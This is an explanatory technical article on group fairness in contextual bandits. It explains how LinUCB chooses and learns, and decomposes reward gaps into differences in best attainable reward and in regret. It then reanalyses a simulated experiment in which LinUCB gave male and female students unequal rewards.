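# Fairness in contextual bandits: how reward-maximising algorithms can leave one group of users with less

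## How LinUCB chooses and learns

In a contextual bandit problem, an algorithm picks one option for each user who arrives, observes only that option's reward, and uses the rewards it has seen to make better choices for later users. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler can find out which machine pays best only by playing them. "Contextual" means that the algorithm receives some information about the user and the options before it picks. Websites use such algorithms to select articles and advertisements, and researchers have applied them to medical treatment and teaching.

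LinUCB, short for "linear upper confidence bound", is one of the best-known algorithms for contextual bandits. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) introduced it in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* to choose which story Yahoo's front page should feature for each visitor.

*Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Labille and colleagues, 2020) studies how male and female students fare under LinUCB when a service recommends one short mathematics video to every student who logs in. Each video is an *arm*, an option the algorithm can choose. The *context* is a list of numbers describing the student and the videos, such as the student's grade or the video's length. The *reward* is a number for how much the student's performance improves after watching. A round consists of one student, one video and one reward.

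The service never finds out what the same student would have gained from a different video. Unlike an ordinary prediction algorithm, which learns from a finished dataset, a bandit determines through its own choices which data it collects. Suppose a good video happens to do badly with its first three viewers. A service that always shows the video with the highest estimated reward may drop it for good and never collect the observations that would correct the mistake. So the service sometimes has to *explore*, showing a video whose reward is uncertain in order to learn about it, instead of *exploiting* what it already knows by showing the apparent best. This puts the risk on the student who gets the uncertain video, though most of the benefit goes to later students.

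The simplest way to explore is to show a random video to a small fraction of students. LinUCB explores without randomness, by favouring the arms whose reward estimates are least certain for the current student.

### Estimate, width, choice, update

LinUCB assumes that an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context. If the context x is a column of d numbers and θ is a column of d unknown coefficients, the expected reward is xᵀθ, the sum of each number times its coefficient. This assumption lets the service generalise from one student to others. Without it, the service would have to learn about every possible student profile separately, and most profiles turn up only once.

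In the original version, every arm has its own coefficients. For each arm, the algorithm stores a d×d matrix A, which starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and a column b of d numbers, all of which start at zero. Each round then runs as follows.

1. For each arm, compute the estimated coefficients θ̂ = A⁻¹b. This is ridge regression: it finds the coefficients that best fit the arm's past rewards, with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty pulls the estimates towards zero, strongly when the arm has little data and hardly at all when it has a lot.
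2. Compute the arm's estimated reward for the present student, xᵀθ̂, and its *confidence width*, α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), where α is a positive number that the designer sets.
3. Show the arm for which the estimate plus the width is largest.
4. Observe the reward r. For the chosen arm only, add xxᵀ to A and add r times x to b.

The width makes LinUCB explore. The matrix A accumulates the contexts of the students who have watched the video. If many of them resembled the present student, A is large in the direction of x, so its inverse in that direction and the width are small. If few did, the width is large, even if thousands of students unlike this one have watched the video. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, work out the special case with no differences between users, where √(xᵀA⁻¹x) reduces to 1/√(N+1). N is the number of times the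 algorithm has chosen the arm, so four times as much data roughly halves the width.

### One round by hand

Suppose the context has two numbers, one for how much of the student's current coursework is algebra and one for how much is geometry, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Every earlier student was studying either only algebra, with context (1, 0), or only geometry, with context (0, 1). A new student is studying both and has context (0.6, 0.8). There are two videos, and α is 1.

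| | Video 1 | Video 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra students so far | 8, total reward 4.5 | 3, total reward 2.0 |
| Geometry students so far | 15, total reward 8.0 | 3, total reward 1.5 |
| Diagonal of A (other entries are 0) | 9 and 16 | 4 and 4 |
| b | (4.5, 8.0) | (2.0, 1.5) |
| θ̂ = A⁻¹b | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.375) |
| Estimated reward xᵀθ̂ | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| xᵀA⁻¹x | 0.36/9 + 0.64/16 = 0.08 | 0.36/4 + 0.64/4 = 0.25 |
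| Confidence width | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Estimate plus width | 0.98 | 1.10 |

LinUCB shows video 2 even though video 1 has the higher estimate. Video 2's estimate is based on only six viewers, so it could plausibly be the better video, and the width raises its score to account for that.

Suppose the student's reward is 0.4. LinUCB adds xxᵀ to the matrix of video 2, so its diagonal entries become 4.36 and 4.64 and its off-diagonal entries become 0.48. The vector b becomes (2.24, 1.82). For a second student with the same context, the estimate for video 2 is now 0.56 and the width is 0.45. Their sum, 1.01, is still higher than video 1's, so the second student also gets video 2. If that reward is also 0.4, the sum falls to 0.94 and a third such student gets video 1. By then, two students have watched a video that suits them badly so that LinUCB could learn this.

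If α were below about 0.46, the first student would have seen video 1, because video 2's wider confidence interval would no longer make up for its lower estimate. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off in Yahoo's data from May 2009. Clicks during learning often rose and then fell as α increased, because the algorithm missed good articles when α was very small and wasted visits on poor ones when it was very large.

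### Setting α in theory and in practice

In theory, α should be large enough that, with high probability, the true expected reward lies within one width of the estimate. Li and colleagues proposed α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), where δ is the tolerated probability of error; for δ = 0.05 this gives about 2.4. Their formula treats past rewards as independent, but they are not, because the algorithm used earlier rewards to pick each arm. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári pointed out this mistake in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011) and proved a valid width that allows for the dependence. Their α grows slowly with the number of rounds T, roughly as √(d log T).

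Practitioners mostly tune α instead of using the value from theory. Li and colleagues warned that the theoretical value may be needlessly large and tuned α on one day of traffic. Huang and colleagues used a growing α in their proofs but a fixed, tuned one in their experiments.

Until recently, it was unclear whether a guarantee for LinUCB still holds when a tuned α replaces the theoretical one. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues, 2026) proves that any fixed α above zero still works in the long run if the available arms form a smoothly curved set, such as a ball. For arms that form a polygon, the paper constructs a case in which a small α can make the algorithm lose a constant amount per round forever, with a probability that does not shrink over time. A catalogue of videos is a finite list of points, so it has corners and the result for curved sets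 does not cover it. A proof about LinUCB with the theoretical α therefore does not automatically apply to an experiment that used a tuned one.

### Separate or shared coefficients

LinUCB comes in two main versions, which *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) lists as separate algorithms. The worked round used the version with one coefficient vector per arm, so a reward from video 2 changed only the estimates for video 2.

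In the other version, all arms share one vector θ, one A and one b. The arms differ only in their contexts, so each video needs its own column of numbers for each student. Every reward changes the estimate for every arm with a related context. A good result for one short video raises the estimates for other short videos, including those nobody has watched.

Sharing coefficients helps when data are scarce. Li and colleagues compared the version with separate coefficients to a hybrid that shares some of them. With all the Yahoo data, the separate version got 12.5% more clicks than a simple algorithm that ignored user features, and the hybrid got 8.4% more. With only 1% of the data to learn from, the separate version got 12% more and the hybrid 20.1% more.

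In the shared version, if the context only lists the student's features and the video's features, the student's features add the same amount to every video's estimate, so the estimates rank the videos in the same order for every student. Matching videos to students requires a context that contains products of student and video features, such as "geometry student times geometry video". Li and colleagues built 36 such products from six user numbers and six article numbers. Separate coefficients avoid the problem because each video has its own weights for the student's features.

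Fairness research uses both versions. Huang and colleagues describe LinUCB with separate coefficients, but the regret bound they quote for it assumes shared ones. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, assume one shared vector in their theorems on majority and minority users. The separate version is a special case of the shared one in which each of K videos has its own block of d positions in a long context and the other blocks are filled with zeros. The number of coefficients then grows from d to K times d, and any bound that depends on d grows with it.

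### Regret and its standard bound

Total reward alone is a poor measure of how well an algorithm learns, because it also depends on how good the available videos are. Researchers therefore compare the algorithm with an ideal service that knows the true coefficients. *Regret* is the expected reward of the best arm for the arriving user minus the expected reward of the arm the algorithm chose, summed over all rounds:

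R(T) = Σₜ (x*ₜᵀθ − xₜᵀθ)

Here x*ₜ is the context of the best arm in round t, and xₜ is the context of the chosen arm. If the two students in the worked example would each have an average reward of 0.7 with video 1 but 0.4 with video 2, which they were shown, their two rounds add 0.6 to the regret.

For LinUCB with shared coefficients and a valid α, the standard bound on regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The proof bounds the regret of each round. If every true expected reward lies within one width of its estimate, the best arm's expected reward is at most its estimate plus its width. That sum is at most the chosen arm's sum, because LinUCB chooses the arm with the largest. The chosen arm's expected reward is at most two widths below its sum, so the round's regret is at most twice the chosen arm's width.

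The widths of the chosen arms cannot stay large, because each choice adds to A in the direction just tried and there are only d independent directions. Foster and Rakhlin show that if no context is longer than 1, the quantities xᵀA⁻¹x for the chosen arms add up to at most 2d log(1 + T/d) over all T rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the widths then add up to at most α√(2dT log(1 + T/d)). Since α is of order √(d log T), this bound is of order d√T log T, which matches the bound that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved.

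Because √T grows more slowly than T, the regret is *sublinear*. With four times as many students, the regret roughly doubles, so the average loss per student roughly halves. In general, no algorithm can improve on d√T by more than logarithmic factors. For problems with a finite number of arms, however, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) proved a smaller bound, of order √(dT), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*. The number of arms enters this bound only through a logarithm.

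### One sum for all users

Total reward and regret are both sums over rounds, and each round counts the same whoever the user is. The context may well include a student's gender, but LinUCB treats it like any other number it uses to predict rewards. Yahoo's raw user features included gender and ten age bands, but Li and colleagues reported click rates for all visitors together.

Replacing LinUCB with a newer algorithm such as SquareCB does not change this, because SquareCB's guarantee also concerns regret summed over all users. Foster and Rakhlin count LinUCB among the first generation of contextual bandit algorithms and describe later methods such as SquareCB as the current standard. Uber and Expedia are among the companies that have deployed SquareCB or its selection rule. SquareCB chooses arms at random, giving lower probability to arms whose estimates are further below the best. It works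 with flexible prediction models for which adding a confidence width can fail badly.

A bound on total regret does not determine how the regret is divided among students. Suppose 100,000 students use the video service and the total regret is 1,000, or 0.01 per student. The total would be the same if a group of 5,000 lost 0.2 each and the other students lost nothing. No round has negative regret, so a group's regret can never exceed the total, and the average loss of a group that stays at 5% of arrivals does tend to zero. But the bound allows that group an average loss twenty times the average it allows for the whole population. Because the bound grows with √T, the group needs about 400 times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee. A reward gap, which is a difference between two groups' mean rewards, can exist even when every student has zero regret, because regret compares each student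 only with the best video available to that student.

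## What a reward gap between groups measures

To compare groups of students with one another, Huang and colleagues split the rounds by a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and compute each group's *cumulative mean reward*, the average of all rewards its members have received so far:

r̄ₛ = (1/|Tₛ|) Σ rₜ, summed over the rounds t in Tₛ

Tₛ is the set of rounds in which the arriving student belongs to group s, and |Tₛ| is the number of those rounds. If 400 female students have collected a total reward of 300, their cumulative mean reward is 0.75. If the male students' mean is 0.80, the *reward gap* is 0.05.

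Huang and colleagues call an algorithm fair if the two expected means are equal. Because exact equality is a strict standard, they add a tolerance τ and call the algorithm unfair only when the means differ by more than τ. They leave the value of τ to whoever applies the definition. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that learn from records of past decisions. They suggest setting the tolerance to the gap under the logging policy, the rule that made those decisions. A new policy must then be no more unequal than the old one, but the old inequality counts as acceptable.

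The two papers also measure slightly different things. Guo and colleagues compare the rewards that one fixed policy would give each group. A cumulative mean, by contrast, includes the early rounds, when the algorithm had little data, so it responds slowly to change. If the gap is 0.10 over the first 1,000 rounds and zero over the next 1,000, the cumulative gap at the end is still 0.05, provided each group's share of arrivals is the same in both periods.

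Huang and colleagues motivate their definition with two ninth-graders, Alice and Bob, who have the same grade average and differ only in gender. But the definition averages rewards over everyone in each group, so if the male and female students also differ in preparation, the gap includes the effect of that difference.

### Best attainable reward minus regret

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, define a group's regret by counting only the rounds in which a member of that group arrives. They then write the group's total expected reward as the total its members would get from their best arms, minus the group's regret. Dividing by the group's number of rounds turns this into a statement about means:

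M = M* − L

M is the group's expected mean reward. M* is its *best attainable reward*, the mean it would get if every member received the best arm available to them. L is its *mean regret*, the average loss per round from choosing other arms. The equation follows from the definition of regret, since the chosen arm's expected reward in each round is the best arm's minus that round's regret.

Subtracting the equation for group 2 from the equation for group 1 gives an identity for the reward gap:

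M₁ − M₂ = (M*₁ − M*₂) − (L₁ − L₂)

The reward gap between two groups equals the gap in their best attainable reward minus the gap in their mean regret. Two invented examples show different ways these two gaps can combine.

| | Example 1: group 1 | Example 1: group 2 | Example 2: group 1 | Example 2: group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable reward | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mean regret | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 |
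| Mean reward | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reward gap | 0.11 | | 0 | |

In example 1, group 2 is worse off for two reasons. Its best videos help it less, which accounts for 0.06 of the gap, and the algorithm finds those videos less often, which accounts for the other 0.05. In example 2, the groups receive equal rewards, so the algorithm meets the parity condition exactly, but group 1 bears all the regret, which a comparison of rewards alone would miss.

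*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) proves an identity similar to this identity for services to homeless households. A household's improvement is how much better it does than it would have done with its least helpful service, and its regret is how much worse it does than it would have done with its most helpful one. Under any allocation, the gap between groups in mean improvement plus the gap in mean regret equals the gap in how much the most helpful service can add over the least helpful.

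They apply this to 3,375 households that received transitional housing, rapid rehousing or emergency shelter. The utility of a service is the estimated probability that the household will not return to homeless services within two years. Moving from the worst service to the best adds 0.07 to this probability on average for households without children, and 0.04 for households with children. The gap between the groups in improvement over the worst service and the gap in loss relative to the best therefore add up to about 0.03, however caseworkers assign the services. If both groups improve equally, households without children lose about 0.03 more, and if both lose equally, households without children improve by about 0.03 more. Which group the caseworkers' actual allocation favoured depended on the measure used.

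Housing programmes have limited places, so some households would miss their best service even if caseworkers had perfect information. A video service has no such limit, so its regret comes only from information it lacks or does not use.

### What happens to the gap as the algorithm learns

Suppose total regret is sublinear and each group keeps a fixed share of the rounds. Because no round has negative regret, each group's mean regret tends to zero. If the mix of users and videos also stays the same, the only term left in the identity is the gap in best attainable reward, and the reward gap converges to it.

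For example, suppose two groups are the same size and the total regret is 10√T. After 10,000 rounds the total is 1,000, so one group's mean regret could be as high as 0.2, and the reward gap may be a poor measure of what the best videos could achieve. After a million rounds the total is 10,000, and neither group's mean regret can exceed 0.02. The reward gap is then within 0.02 of the gap in best attainable reward.

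The reward gap can shrink or grow as the algorithm learns. In example 1, it would shrink from 0.11 to 0.06 as both groups' mean regrets fell to zero. In example 2, it would grow from zero to 0.10, because group 1 would gain from better choices and group 2 already has its best videos. The gap can therefore widen while the algorithm gets better for one group and no worse for the other.

Baek and Farias also distinguish gaps caused by learning from gaps with other causes. They study how to share the reward lost to exploration fairly between groups, and point out that this problem would vanish if the algorithm knew every arm's expected reward. Even with that knowledge, groups would still have unequal access to good arms.

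### What exact parity costs

Now suppose group 1's best attainable reward exceeds group 2's by D, where D is above zero. If the two mean rewards are equal, the identity gives L₁ = D + L₂. Group 2's mean regret cannot be negative, so group 1 must lose at least D per round on average, however much the algorithm has learned about the videos. If group 1 makes up a share p of the rounds, total regret is at least p × D × T, so it grows linearly with T.

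With D = 0.06, equal group sizes and a million rounds, exact parity leads to a regret of at least 30,000. The learning algorithm with regret 10√T loses 10,000 over the same period. Allowing a tolerance reduces the regret from parity, but that regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With τ = 0.02, group 1 must lose 0.04 in each of its rounds, or 20,000 in total. This loss disappears only if the tolerance is at least D.

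Once group 2 receives its best videos, the only way to close the rest of the gap is to give group 1 worse ones, which does nothing for group 2. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Before that point, the gap may include regret that the algorithm can remove without making anyone worse off. In example 1, reducing group 2's mean regret from 0.08 to zero would narrow the gap from 0.11 to 0.03 without changing group 1's reward. Raising group 2's reward any further would require better videos, because no selection rule can change M*.

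Huang and colleagues write that their algorithm Fair-LinUCB, which adds a fairness term to each arm's score in LinUCB, guarantees no reward gap. They also prove a regret bound that grows no faster than LinUCB's, roughly with √T. By the arithmetic above, both statements can hold in the long run only if the two groups have the same best attainable reward.

### Which best choice counts

A group's best attainable reward depends on what the algorithm is allowed to know. Suppose half of a group studies algebra and half studies geometry. There is one video for each subject, and each gives a reward of 0.9 to students of that subject and 0.5 to the others. If the service knows each student's subject, the group's best attainable average is 0.9. If it doesn't, it averages 0.7 whichever video it shows, so its mean regret relative to 0.9 stays at 0.2 however long it learns. To reduce that regret, the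 service would need to see which subject each student is taking.

A group's mean regret therefore includes both what the group loses while the algorithm is still learning and what it loses because the algorithm lacks, or may not use, information about its users. Only the first loss fades with time. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) proves that a group-blind policy, one that does not use the arriving user's group membership, has linear regret whenever the best recommendation for the whole population is suboptimal for at least one group. The convergence result above requires sublinear total regret, so it does not apply in that case.

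For individual groups, Ling and Ziani use a different benchmark, the best fixed set of items that a service could show to every member. In the algebra and geometry example, with one video at a time, that benchmark is 0.7. A service that sees the subject and averages 0.85 has a mean regret of 0.05 against each student's own best video but −0.15 against the group's best single video. The identity holds with either benchmark as long as M* and L use the same one. However, the choice of benchmark changes the split between the two terms and the argument about convergence, which relied on regret never being negative. To interpret a group's reported regret, readers therefore need to know its benchmark.

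### The cause of a gap

A gap of 0.11 could arise as in example 1. It could also come entirely from videos that suit one group better, or entirely from worse choices for the other group. New videos may help if the gap comes from the videos, while more data or more careful exploration may help if it comes from the choices.

To tell these cases apart, an analyst must estimate each group's best attainable reward, but the service never observes what a student would have gained from videos it did not show. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by simulating rewards from coefficients they set themselves, so they know the best video for every student. Mashiat and colleagues use a statistical model to predict how each household would have done under services it did not receive. Such predictions contain errors, and an analyst who takes the highest of several noisy estimates as the best attainable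 reward will tend to overstate it, especially for a small group.

Even a reliable estimate of a group's mean regret does not identify its cause. The algorithm may have seen too few members of the group or lacked a relevant feature. The presence of another group in the same system may also have changed the group's regret, an effect called a group externality.

### How large a gap chance can produce

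Huang and colleagues test their algorithms on 1,000 male and 1,000 female users. If individual rewards have standard deviation σ and are independent, the standard error of the difference between two group means is

σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. For rewards with σ = 0.2 and 1,000 users per group, this is 0.009, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.018 on either side of the measured gap. For a yes-or-no reward with an average near one half, σ is 0.5, the standard error is 0.022 and the interval extends 0.044 each way. A measured gap of 0.03 would be hard to attribute to chance in the first case and easy in the second. With the yes-or-no reward, the margin falls to 0.03 only at about 2,100 users per group.

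The precision of a measured gap depends largely on the size of the smaller group. If the same 2,000 users were split 1,900 to 100, the margin for the yes-or-no reward would be 0.10 instead of 0.044. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports that in its case studies the uncertainty for small groups was often too large to support any firm statement about unfairness. The problem grows when analysts combine attributes, because ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes confidence intervals around each fairness measure as a direct remedy.

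Noise also inflates the usual measures of disparity, so an interval alone is not enough. Huang and colleagues report the absolute value of the gap, which can never be negative. With a yes-or-no reward and a true gap of zero, that value would still average about 0.018 with 1,000 users per group and 0.08 with 50. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) examines this upward bias in comparisons across many groups and proposes a corrected estimator. It also finds that bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the data, can miss the true disparity far more often than they should, because they surround an estimate that is already too high.

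The standard-error formula is also weak here because it treats users as independent, while a bandit uses earlier users' rewards to choose for later ones. Suppose early luck decides which of two videos an algorithm settles on. In half of all runs the video gives group 1 an extra 0.05, and in the other half it gives group 2 an extra 0.05. With σ = 0.2 and 1,000 users per group, every run would show a gap well outside the margin of 0.018. The algorithm would still satisfy Huang and colleagues' parity condition, because the groups' expected means are equal even though one group receives less in each run. Repeating a simulation with different arrival orders reveals this kind of variation, but adding users to a single run may not.

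Statisticians have begun to work out which calculations remain valid for data that LinUCB collects. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) notes that ordinary confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should under many adaptive algorithms, and gives conditions for valid inference, which LinUCB meets. In *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB*, Fan, Tan and Wei (2025) prove that the errors in LinUCB's estimated coefficients approach a normal distribution when the available arms form a ball. Those errors shrink with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving them takes sixteen times as much data instead of the usual four. These results concern the coefficients that predict rewards and do not directly give a confidence interval for the gap between two groups' mean rewards.

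### Whether the rewards are comparable

When we compare two groups by their reward gap, we assume that 0.1 of reward means the same for both. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, part of the reward depends on the student's education level, which no video can change. If one group had a higher average education level, its mean reward and best attainable reward would rise by the same amount, so its regret would stay the same. The reward gap would then reflect an advantage the students already had.

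Subtracting a baseline removes such a constant, but gains over a baseline can be measured in absolute or proportional terms, and the two can favour different groups. In a simulation by Mashiat and colleagues, three services give one group average utilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the other 0.4, 0.5 and 0.63. Under random assignment, the first group averages 0.10 more than it would get from its worst service and the second 0.11 more, so the second group appears to do better. But as a proportion of the worst service's utility, the first group gains 50% and the second about 28%. Which comparison is fairer depends on what the utility stands for, so it cannot be determined from the data alone.

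These difficulties arose together in a quiz game at a German university, where Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) ran a bandit for 25 days (*Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*). Each day, participants could answer ten multiple-choice questions from a catalogue of 1,347. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers randomly assigned 356 of the 713 registered users to personalised questions and the other 357 to random ones. The algorithm was a form of Thompson sampling rather than LinUCB. It draws a plausible success rate for each cluster of questions and favours clusters with high draws.

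Only 385 people opened any question. Measuring how a user's accuracy changed between the first and last weeks required answers from both periods, and only 52 users in the four largest faculties qualified, 23 with personalised questions and 29 with random ones. Accuracy rose by 0.046 in the personalised group and fell by 0.017 in the random group, a difference of 0.062 with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.119. Across all faculties, the difference was only about 0.03, which chance could easily explain.

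Lebedeva and colleagues declined to draw conclusions about subgroups from 52 users in four strata, and a rough calculation supports that decision. The width of their interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.10 between users. If the strata were equal in size, each would contain 13 people, and only about six of them would have received personalised questions. The benefit of personalisation would then have to differ between two strata by about 0.16 to be distinguishable from noise, which is about two and a half times the overall benefit they measured.

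A larger sample would not have shown whether correct answers reflected learning. Lebedeva and colleagues warn that an algorithm rewarded for correctness may favour easier questions for some users. A group that received easier questions would score higher without having learned more. Dropout can also distort a group's mean, which covers only the people who keep playing. If half of a group averages 0.8 and half averages 0.4, its mean is 0.60. If half of the weaker players then leave, the mean rises to 0.67 although nobody has improved. The researchers therefore recommend that operators define monitoring groups of adequate size in advance and report which questions each group's members received, how many they answered correctly and how many members took part.

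## Student videos: how LinUCB came to favour one gender

In 2020, Huang and colleagues tested LinUCB on simulated students. Women received a mean reward 0.037 higher than men, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote the reward formula, which treated both genders alike. The only built-in difference between the groups was that more of the videos had a female speaker. Because the researchers published the formula, we can estimate how much of the gap came from the available videos and how much from the way LinUCB chose among them.

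### The simulated students and videos

Huang and colleagues found no public dataset that suited their problem, so they combined two unrelated ones. The simulated students come from *Adult*, a dataset of 1994 US census records that the University of California, Irvine, distributes for testing prediction methods. It covers people over 16 who reported working hours, so the students are adults with jobs, and nobody measured what they learned from a video.

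The videos come from a collection of 1,580 YouTube videos that lists each one's length, rating, number of views and similar facts. The collection does not record who speaks in a video, so the researchers assigned each speaker a gender at random, with equal odds. Their main catalogue contains 100 videos, 30 with a male speaker and 70 with a female speaker.

About two thirds of the census records describe men, but Huang and colleagues sampled 1,500 men and 1,500 women for training and 1,000 of each for testing, so a shortage of data about one gender cannot explain the gap. LinUCB kept learning during the test phase, and the published means cover only the test users.

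Of the 134 numbers in the context, 107 describe the student and 26 describe the video. The last, *gender match*, is 1 if the student and the speaker have the same gender and 0 otherwise. *Fairness-aware Bandit-based Recommendation* (Huang, Labille and colleagues, 2021), a shorter conference version, reports a value of 0.5 for α, which scales the confidence width.

Only three of the 134 numbers affect the reward:

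reward = 0.3 × video rating + 0.4 × education level + 0.3 × gender match

Rating and education level both run from 0 to 1, and education has five steps. For a female student with an education level of 0.5 and a video with a rating of 0.9, the reward is 0.27 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.77 if the speaker is a woman and 0.47 if the speaker is a man. The main experiment adds no random noise, so the same student and video always produce the same reward.

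Huang and colleagues assume the gender preference, which they justify in the 2022 journal version with two studies in which students learned more from teachers of their own gender. Those studies were about teachers, and Huang and colleagues chose the weight of 0.3 themselves. The simulation can show how LinUCB treats two groups with such a preference, but not whether real students have one.

### What LinUCB did

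Huang and colleagues ran LinUCB with three mixes of speakers. They also used the catalogue with 70 male speakers to test whether the order of training users matters. In one run, all 1,500 women came before the 1,500 men, and in the other, the men came first. The test users arrived in mixed order in both runs.

| Speakers and training order | Men's mean reward | Women's mean reward | Gap | Mean regret, both groups |
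|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 male, 70 female | 0.802 | 0.839 | 0.037 for women | 0.050 |
| 50 male, 50 female | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.012 for men | 0.053 |
| 70 male, 30 female | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.029 for men | 0.061 |
| 70 male, 30 female, women first | 0.822 | 0.816 | 0.006 for men | 0.052 |
| 70 male, 30 female, men first | 0.834 | 0.795 | 0.039 for men | 0.057 |

Women did better when more of the speakers were female, and men did better when more were male. This reversal rules out a fixed advantage of one gender as the main cause. If women had been better educated, for example, they would have stayed ahead whatever the mix of speakers.

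As a control, Huang and colleagues removed gender match from the reward and weighted rating and education at 0.5 each. The gap fell to 0.006, and mean regret was 0.037. With this reward, the highest-rated video is best for everyone, so a gap can come only from a difference in education between the groups or from LinUCB choosing worse videos for one of them.

If education accounted for the whole 0.006 in the control, the same difference would contribute roughly 0.005 to the result of the main experiment, where education has a weight of 0.4. The difference could be larger if regret offset it in the control, but the reversal between catalogues makes a much larger one unlikely.

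### How much of the gap came from the catalogue

The reward gap equals the gap in best attainable reward minus the gap in mean regret. A mismatch between the student's gender and the speaker's lowers the reward by 0.3, as much as going from the lowest rating to the highest raises it. A higher rating can therefore at most cancel out a mismatch, so each student's best video is the top-rated one with a speaker of their own gender.

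Women had 70 candidates and men had 30, and the best of 70 videos will usually be a little better than the best of 30. If ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n videos would have an average rating of n/(n + 1), which is 0.968 for 30 videos and 0.986 for 70. After multiplying by the weight of 0.3, this difference adds about 0.005 to the reward, or roughly a seventh of the measured gap.

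Even that is probably too generous. In 2009 YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that the overwhelming majority of rated videos had five stars. If the simulated catalogue resembles the site, both genders almost certainly had a matching video with a top rating, so their best attainable rewards were the same apart from education.

A chance draw of videos could have produced a larger difference, but for the catalogue to account for the full 0.037, the best male-speaker video would have to be rated about 0.12 below the best female-speaker video. If ratings were evenly spread, this would happen in about 1% of draws. The catalogue with 70 male speakers would then also have needed a similar coincidence in the opposite direction.

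Most of the gap must therefore come from regret. The published figures allow an estimate of how regret was divided between men and women. Because the two test groups are the same size, adding mean regret to the average of the two groups' mean rewards gives the average best attainable reward, which is 0.871 in all five runs, up to rounding. If women's best attainable reward was 0.005 higher than men's in the main run, men lost about 0.066 in reward per video through LinUCB's choices, about twice the 0.034 that women lost.

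### Why men paid more for LinUCB's mistakes

A video chosen at random from the main catalogue has a 70% chance of matching a woman and a 30% chance of matching a man. Since a match is worth 0.3, a random choice gives women 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 more than men on average. This gap can arise even if LinUCB treats men and women the same, because there are more female speakers, so a video chosen for reasons unrelated to the student's gender is more likely to have one.

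The following calculation estimates how often LinUCB would have to choose this way to produce a gap of 0.037. It is only illustrative, because it assumes that LinUCB shows a random video in some share of the rounds and the best video in the rest, whereas real LinUCB picks videos whose reward is uncertain.

The first assumption is that all videos have nearly the same rating. Showing a random video then gives a regret of 0.21 for men and 0.09 for women, or 0.15 on average. To reach the measured mean regret of 0.050, LinUCB would have to show a random video in a third of the rounds. The reward gap would be a third of the 0.12 difference between men and women, or 0.04.

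If ratings are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, a random video will usually also have a poor rating. Choosing one then loses about 0.29 in reward on average, so random choices in only 17% of rounds are enough to account for the regret. The gap, including the 0.005 from the catalogue, would be about 0.025.

The measured gap of 0.037 lies between these two figures. For the catalogue with 70 male speakers, where mean regret was 0.061, the same method predicts a gap between 0.029 and 0.049 in men's favour, and Huang and colleagues measured 0.029. Untargeted choices could therefore produce gaps of the measured size without any further difference between men and women, though the agreement does not prove that they did.

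LinUCB still made many poor choices after 3,000 training users, even though the reward had no noise and depended on only three numbers. The algorithm is not told which numbers matter, and in the version that Huang and colleagues print, it also keeps separate coefficients for each video. With 100 videos, the average video had 30 training viewers from whom to estimate 134 coefficients. A video that had done well with women of one age and occupation could still have a wide confidence interval for a man of a different age and occupation.

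### What noise and training order add

The 2021 conference version provides a further test of this explanation. Huang and colleagues added random noise with a mean of zero to each reward and reran LinUCB on the catalogue with 70 female speakers. The noise makes learning harder but does not change which video is best for a student or how good it is on average. If the gap comes from learning, noise should widen it, and most of the lost reward should be in the group with fewer matching videos.

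At the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap between men's and women's mean rewards was 0.113, up from 0.031 without noise. Men's mean reward fell from 0.807 to 0.715, while women's fell only from 0.838 to 0.828. If the published means include the noise in the measured rewards, that noise alone could shift the gap by about 0.044 in either direction. The gap widened by 0.082, so most of the increase probably reflects worse choices for men.

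The gap was 0.006 when the women came first in training and 0.039 when the men did. Both runs used the same mix of speakers, and the order of the training users cannot change the reward that test users would get from the best videos. If the two runs also used the same test users and videos, the whole difference of 0.033 must come from regret.

Each group did better when it came first in the training data. Women averaged 0.816 when they came first and 0.795 when they came second, while men averaged 0.834 and 0.822. Huang and colleagues report this pattern without explaining it. One plausible reason is that the second group starts with estimates learned from the first. After 1,500 men, videos with male speakers have high estimated rewards and videos with female speakers have low ones. These estimates depend partly on features that men and women share, such as age and occupation, so they partly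 carry over to the first women who arrive. LinUCB then shows women some badly matched videos before their rewards correct the estimates.

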